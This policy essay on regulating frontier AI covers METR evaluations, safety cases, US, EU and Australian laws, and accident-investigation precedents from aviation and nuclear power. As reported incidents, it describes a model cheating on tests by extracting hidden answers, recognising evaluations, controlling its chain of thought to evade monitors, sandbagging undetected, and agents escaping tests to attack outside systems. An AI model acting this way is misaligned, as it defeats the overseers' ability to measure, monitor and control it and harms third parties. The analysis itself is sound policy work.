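METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Even a perfect score on those five would be weak evidence, because a model that succeeds at 55% of such tasks would still complete all five about one time in 20. If a model failed one of the five, testers could rule out only success rates below about 34%, so they could not confidently say that it completes most tasks of that length.

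Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the rules of the task as cheating. Sol, for example, extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

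| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

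There are reasonable arguments for scoring the attempts either way. A model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the software, but finding the answer may take the sort of skill that worries a regulator responsible for preventing cyberattacks. That regulator would want to see both scores.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the company being assessed. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that this review was only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. Even so, it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal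 oversight".

Tests with longer tasks would help but, like larger laboratory trials, they may be finished too late for the model in question. Timing a skilled person on a month-long task takes a month, and a useful test needs dozens of such tasks.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests of how a model tends to behave can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation.

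Passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.3%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test and also passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

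METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's bad behaviour because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that testers cannot settle this with ordinary pre-release tests because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

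Many developers also monitor a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but this text has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

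In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved half as much, or that it misbehaved just as much but monitors caught half as much of it. The first explanation has some support, because OpenAI found evasion mainly when it had instructed the model to evade, and its other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. But a regulator who saw only the number of flags could not tell which explanation was correct.

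### Could an inspector examine the model itself?

Test awareness would matter less if inspectors could check a model's internal workings. *When code isn’t law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that inspectors cannot do this the way they would for older technologies. Engineers design an aircraft part for a purpose, and an inspector can compare the part with its specification. A deep-learning system's behaviour emerges unpredictably from training, so developers cannot specify it in advance and auditors cannot check the system directly against a regulation.

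Judge and colleagues would still regulate AI through an expert agency, a model that has worked in aviation and nuclear power. They want governments to consolidate authority over AI, license it, require disclosures about training data and modelling, and be able to intervene quickly. These powers would contain the risks from today's opaque models while researchers look for designs whose safety they can prove. They also propose formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification.

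Formal verification is the proposal least likely to work for current models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect it to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted how practical it is even for simpler software. It would also require a precise statement of what a model must never do. "Never help anyone make a pathogen" isn't precise enough, because making pathogens overlaps with medical research. The other proposals don't depend on a proof. An agency can license or withdraw a model that nobody fully understands, although it will have less reason to be confident in its decision.

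Since Judge and colleagues wrote, research on what happens inside models, known as interpretability, has made the claim about auditing look somewhat too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a model reached its answers. They found, for instance, that it chose possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

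A second experiment from 2025 is closer to a regulator's problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that an inspector with enough access can find some hidden problems, at least when researchers have planted them, but it doesn't show that a model is safe when an inspector finds nothing.

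This gap remained in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that its findings about Astra underscored the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Judge and colleagues therefore still seem to be right that nobody can certify a frontier model by inspecting its internals, although inspectors can now learn something from them.

### The parts of a safety case

If no single test or inspection is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to fields such as oil drilling and military aviation.

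A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence for each part of the argument. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. Its developer might claim that the chance of anyone using the model to do so over the next six months is acceptably low. The argument could have three parts.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its filters refuse almost every dangerous request | Specialists spend weeks trying to get around them | An attacker finds a method that the specialists missed |
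| Staff spot a customer who gets through, and close the account before the laboratory work is complete | Testers pose as attackers | An attacker spreads the questions over many accounts |
| Nobody steals the weights | Security audits and practice break-ins | A state intelligence agency has more resources than the testers |

Writing the argument down makes it easier to see how the protections relate to each other. Refusals and account monitoring back each other up, because a customer has to defeat both. Neither helps much if someone steals the weights, since the thief can run the model elsewhere and retrain it to stop refusing. A regulator who saw only a high refusal rate could easily miss this. Feakins and colleagues object to a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

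Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers, which may understand the risk better than people do, judge it safe.

As models become more capable, developers have to rely on arguments further down this list, and the evidence becomes harder to check. Testers can test a safeguard by trying to break it. A claim that a model is trustworthy depends on behavioural tests and chains of thought, which are least reliable when the model can recognise a test and control what it writes. An argument that relies on AI advisers also requires evidence that the advisers are trustworthy.

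### How much confidence a safety case deserves

A safety case does not guarantee safety. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of successful flying.

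Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could produce this kind of "paper safety". In older industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and revise it until the system goes out of service, but most AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Their outline for weapons risks starts with the training data, which developers can't completely clear of dangerous information. Developers then add safety training and further safeguards, and someone at the company has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

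Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection, which Feakins and colleagues also discuss. He thinks preparing a safety case has bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. His worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is little evidence against using the two together. A regulator could pay an independent team to write the risk case, which would give the team a motive to find what the developer had missed.

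OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases, but in September 2026 it described them as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each advance in capability. Its guidelines covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not release. They advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits that would block further progress.

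In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the guidelines as far better than existing practice. He doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and was uneasy that they rely on listing dangers one by one. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give a regulator better evidence, because a regulator who sees only successful misbehaviour cannot tell whether a model is trustworthy or just well guarded.

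By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before each new stage. The company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may check these decisions. This process constrains the company, but no outside body has to be convinced by its safety cases.

### Standards without a pass mark

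An outside reviewer would need some agreed measure of how much evidence is enough. Other industries have technical standards for this. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, defines four "safety integrity levels". At the strictest level, a control system in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with the capability levels that AI companies have adopted. The companies wrote these capability levels themselves, whereas the engineering levels are usually based on industry standards.

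Existing AI standards mostly cover how an organisation manages its work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management. A company can be certified under ISO 42001 by having suitable policies, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself, but the certificate doesn't mean that any particular model is safe. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for AI risk that expressly leaves users to decide how much risk is tolerable.

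Other public bodies do not appear to have issued a pass mark for catastrophic risk. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, rather than on frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and has published outlines of safety cases, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and develops guidance.

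AI companies have started to ask for common standards. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards that would define high-quality evidence and set baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

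OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. For the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, for example, has a perplexity of 4.

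Perplexity would be a poor basis for a pass mark. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Even a perfect measurement would indicate general ability rather than danger. The monitoring requirement is more promising, since it addresses a weakness that OpenAI found in Astra, but a standard would still have to set a maximum failure rate for monitors.

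### Which claims a regulator could accept

A regulator can already accept a well-documented claim that a model has a dangerous ability. It can also accept a claim that a model lacks one, if the model failed at even the easy steps when experts gave it all the help they could. That finding should expire when the developer retrains the model or gives it better tools. The claim that safeguards withstand known attack methods is also testable, provided outsiders can repeat the tests.

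Present evidence cannot show that safeguards will withstand attack methods nobody has tried, or that a highly capable model will never act against its developer's wishes. It also cannot show that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000, because testing alone cannot verify probabilities that small, even for aircraft. Yet a regulator that approves a model like Astra for general use has to rely on such claims.

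The decision may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator would have to refuse the most capable models if developers had to prove them safe, but it could refuse almost none if it had to prove that a particular release would cause a catastrophe. The regulator could instead approve a model for a small group of users and widen access as evidence accumulated, much as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's cyber abilities. This would limit misuse while testers learned more, but it would offer less protection against a model that behaved well until it had wider access.

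## The frontier AI laws: duties, audits and powers to stop a model

None of the frontier AI laws passed so far makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The European Union's law lets a regulator restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. California, New York and Illinois mainly require a company to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would add compulsory outside checks or a power to shut a model down.

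The table covers four laws and four proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US Congress in July 2026. Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Australia's government announced its plan on November 10, and Governor Gavin Newsom released California's recommendations on November 18.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Penalty |
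|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW: EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| LAW: California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Nobody routinely | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
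| LAW: New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| LAW: Illinois SB 315 (most duties from January 2028) | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus an annual audit and reports within 72 hours | Independent auditors | Nobody, under this law | Civil action by the Attorney General |
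| PROPOSED: H.R. 9925 | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on revenue and resources | Publish risk plans, report incidents, accept outside review | Private bodies with a federal licence | The Commerce Secretary | Civil or criminal |
| PROPOSED: Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Draft not published |
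| PROPOSED: California's recommendations | Large frontier developers | Meet state safety standards, report incidents within 48 hours | Private bodies with a state licence | State officials, with court review afterwards | Left to legislation |
| PROPOSED: Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly | A new regulator | Not specified | "Significant", amount not set |

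### How the four laws work

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance, and the code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means.

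Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Act gives it four powers:

- It can demand documents from the company.
- It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a company that does not comply.

The Commission can therefore object to a dangerous model even if the company's paperwork is complete. But it acts after release. The Act also doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so a company could dispute any decision against it. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Act largely exempts research and testing before release, although companies that sign the Code are expected to manage risks during development too. The exemption matters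 because the break-in at Hugging Face in July involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks, setting thresholds and applying safeguards, and then to follow it. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and test results. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These summaries can cover models that the developer never releases.

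Because the state enforces each company's own promises, a careful company can be worse off than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises ten weeks of safety testing and does eight, while a rival promises two and does two. Only the first developer has broken the law, even though it tested for four times as long.

California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A California court could add together fines for several violations, but it would take 1,500 maximum fines to reach the EU's limit.

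In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislators later agreed on a version that dropped this prohibition and followed California's law more closely.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes them as annual, independent checks of whether a large developer has complied with its own framework. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped tests it promised to run, but not that it promised too few tests.

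A company could announce that it will release a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, test the model thoroughly, publish accurate results and release it as planned. It would apparently have complied with California's and New York's laws, and an Illinois auditor could confirm that it had kept to its framework. In the EU, it would have failed in its duty to reduce the risk, and the Commission could order it to withdraw the model. The EU therefore regulates the risk itself, if loosely, while the three states mostly regulate what a company writes about it. In practice, a large developer would hesitate to publish such a plan because customers, journalists and courts could read it, and the state laws depend heavily on that pressure.

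### Which models the laws reach

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models than the states' threshold of 10^26. Only a few models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The state laws apply to developers based anywhere if people in those states can use their models.

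Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A harmless model may also exceed it as computing becomes cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of both errors. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 is better than the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, but that its value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

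The revenue test adds a second gap, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue can train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework. Lower revenue doesn't make the company's model any safer. Legislators may reasonably want to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a developer that can pay for training at this scale can probably also pay for writing a safety framework.

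### Trust but verify

The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. He then convened experts to find a different approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up that approach as "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows it.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" behind this design. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

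Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify anything and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism seems right about the law as California passed it. Developers send reports to the state, but SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check them.

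California has since passed two laws that could supply the inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for private "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law appears to require developers to hire these assessors, since the November recommendations would add that requirement.

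Gathering evidence eases the dilemma only if the evidence could change a decision. Legislators can't learn much from catastrophes, which are too rare. They could learn more from near misses, such as AI agents escaping from a test without hurting anyone, because these happen often enough to be counted.

### California's first year

SB 53's clearest result so far is that large developers have published their safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to fit all three states' laws. The frameworks let outsiders compare companies' promises and notice when a company weakens one, as they did when Anthropic loosened its threshold for novel weapons.

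The public has learned much less from incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual summary of combined, anonymised incidents in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the underlying reports from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore have no official count for 2026.

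Many incidents may never be reported to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high threshold for reporting. Companies must report incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A company could still argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, need not be reported.

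The most prominent enforcement action relied on other laws. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it had been open about the incidents.

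The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. This was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI may have told the Office of Emergency Services about some of these incidents in confidence. But if the complaint is accurate, an investigator with a subpoena revealed more in two months than the disclosure law, which was intended to produce such evidence, had made public in almost a year.

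### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure reply that it was never meant to do everything. John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2025 could have left companies running them after newer models had made them obsolete. Singer and colleagues would also build on SB 53, with better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

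Disclosure rules can also reduce the pressure to compete at the expense of safety. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because companies might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety without transparency requirements. A company takes less of a risk by publishing its tests if its rivals have to publish theirs.

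An analyst for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This is largely true, but it is also an argument for a stronger law. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* makes the more specific objection that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. If a company explains exactly where its filters fail, an attacker can use the explanation. Illinois addresses this sensibly by giving officials the full audit and the public a redacted version.

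### Audits and the auditor's incentives

The main weakness of disclosure is that a company describes its own conduct. An outside audit addresses this, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and could deny it access to the next model after a critical report. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports.

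An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this pressure can matter a great deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

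The experiment supports California's November recommendations, which include having state officials assign auditors to companies. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. But pollution is easier to audit than AI, because a second technician can repeat a smoke measurement and the law sets a limit on smoke. AI auditors have no agreed pass mark. Random assignment also works poorly if only two or three organisations can do the audits.

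Some supporters of private auditing want it to do more than check compliance. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who later served on Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would encourage the regulators to develop better tests, perhaps faster than a public agency would.

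Competition could also reward the most lenient private regulator. Because catastrophes are rare, a lax regulator could take most of the customers before any model it had approved caused one. To spot a lax one in time, the government would have to judge the quality of regulators' tests, and it would need its own expertise to do that.

### How many people an agency would need

An agency might not need a large staff. If it took five people four weeks to check an auditor's report on one model, checking 30 models a year would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time employees. Checking 200 models a year would take about 87. The agency would need more people if it repeated the checks whenever a developer changed a model, but by comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 employees in 2024.

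Finding suitable people could be harder than paying for the posts. The list of contributors to *Trust but Verify* suggests how small the field is. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge between government and industry, but they also mean that an official may be checking the work of a former colleague or a future employer.

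Private verification would relieve some of the pressure on public hiring, since an auditor can pay more than a state office. But officials would still have to understand the audit well enough to reject it, or the auditor would in effect be making the decision.

### Prior approval

Under prior approval, a developer cannot release a model until an agency agrees. Regulators approve nuclear plants, airliners and new medicines this way, but none of the regimes in the table clearly requires it for AI models. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November. Requiring an evaluation is weaker than requiring approval, because a company might complete the test and release the model regardless of the result.

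The strongest argument for requiring approval is that a model stays off the market if officials are too overworked or unsure to act. If they only have the power to stop a model, the developer can release it in the meantime and people start to depend on it. Stopping it then means taking it away from customers, which is politically and legally harder than making them wait. Requiring approval also gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence, because poor evidence delays its own product.

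The main objection is that nobody knows what evidence would be enough to approve a model. Without a standard, officials would be guessing when they approved one, yet their decision would carry government authority and a company could later cite it in its defence. If they refused, they could keep a useful model from doctors and programmers for no good reason. Reviews might also be too slow. If a review took six months and a company replaced its leading model every four months, the agency would approve each model after its successor was ready.

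Requiring approval at release would also have missed the July attack, because the agents were in an internal test. To cover that stage, a law would have to require permission to train or test a model, which would intrude much more on research. California's November recommendations move in this direction, with state standards and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more capable AI. They would amount to prior approval only if a developer could not proceed after failing a test.

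### Powers to stop a model

H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new under secretary would license the organisations that assess companies. The bill would also block some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws offering more protection than the federal one, but she had not yet published the new text.

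Anthropic's draft sets a narrower test for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

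Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting this power, especially after the June letter that led it to switch off two models. The safeguard still has merit, because a judge could demand the detailed written evidence that Anthropic said it never received. But the draft shares a weakness with the state laws' definition of catastrophe, since it specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a month, it is unclear whether a judge would call that risk foreseeable.

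Under California's recommendations, officials could instead stop a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the decision in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift it once the danger had passed. This would allow faster shutdowns at the risk of more mistaken ones. The Hugging Face attack lasted just over two days, so even a quick court hearing before a shutdown could have used up much of the time available.

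Another bill in Congress shows how easily such a power could be too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not have applied to that attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas OpenAI's model was unreleased and began the attack during a test.

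A shutdown order also cannot disable published or stolen copies of a model. The order may still be worthwhile, because it removes the easiest way to use the model and stops the company from improving it, but it cannot replace good security before release.

The American proposals for shutdowns don't cover dangers that are more serious than bad paperwork but short of an emergency. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, but it would be hard to call the catastrophe imminent on any given day. The NRC's staff would not accept a reactor with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of core damage merely because nobody expected an accident that week. Technical regulators in other industries spend most of their time on dangers of this kind.

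California's proposed safety standards could fill the gap if they set a maximum level of risk and barred developers who exceeded it from going ahead. Australia might also set such a limit. It announced its plan together with the findings of a review into OpenAI agents' infiltration of a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties, including one to identify and manage serious risks. The government has yet to publish draft legislation or define "serious", so this duty could restrict what companies may release or only require them to write another document.

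## After an accident: reporting, investigation, liability and insurance

Australia's plan for AI rules followed an accident, as did much of aviation and nuclear safety law. Airlines and reactor operators also collect reports of near misses, which lets them fix some weaknesses before anyone dies. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times, but nobody died. Those incidents were an early test of whether AI companies and governments can also learn from near misses.

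### An airline crash and the near miss before it

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and the pilots thought this allowed them to go down to 1,800 feet immediately. The controller thought the pilots were responsible for staying above the hills. The aircraft flew into a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

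Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United encouraged its pilots to report such events, so it heard about this one and warned its other crews, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and courts may not use its conclusions to decide claims for damages. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. A majority of the board attributed the crash to the crew's decision to descend early, which they traced to unclear procedures that pilots and controllers understood differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then clarified when pilots may descend. It also ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with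 an alarm that sounds when the ground is too close.

In 1975 the FAA started a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots hesitated to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year NASA took over the reports. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though this doesn't apply to accidents or crimes.

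### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but when it went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They also inferred from a gauge that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

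The same thing had nearly happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company had not passed this warning on to its customers when the accident happened.

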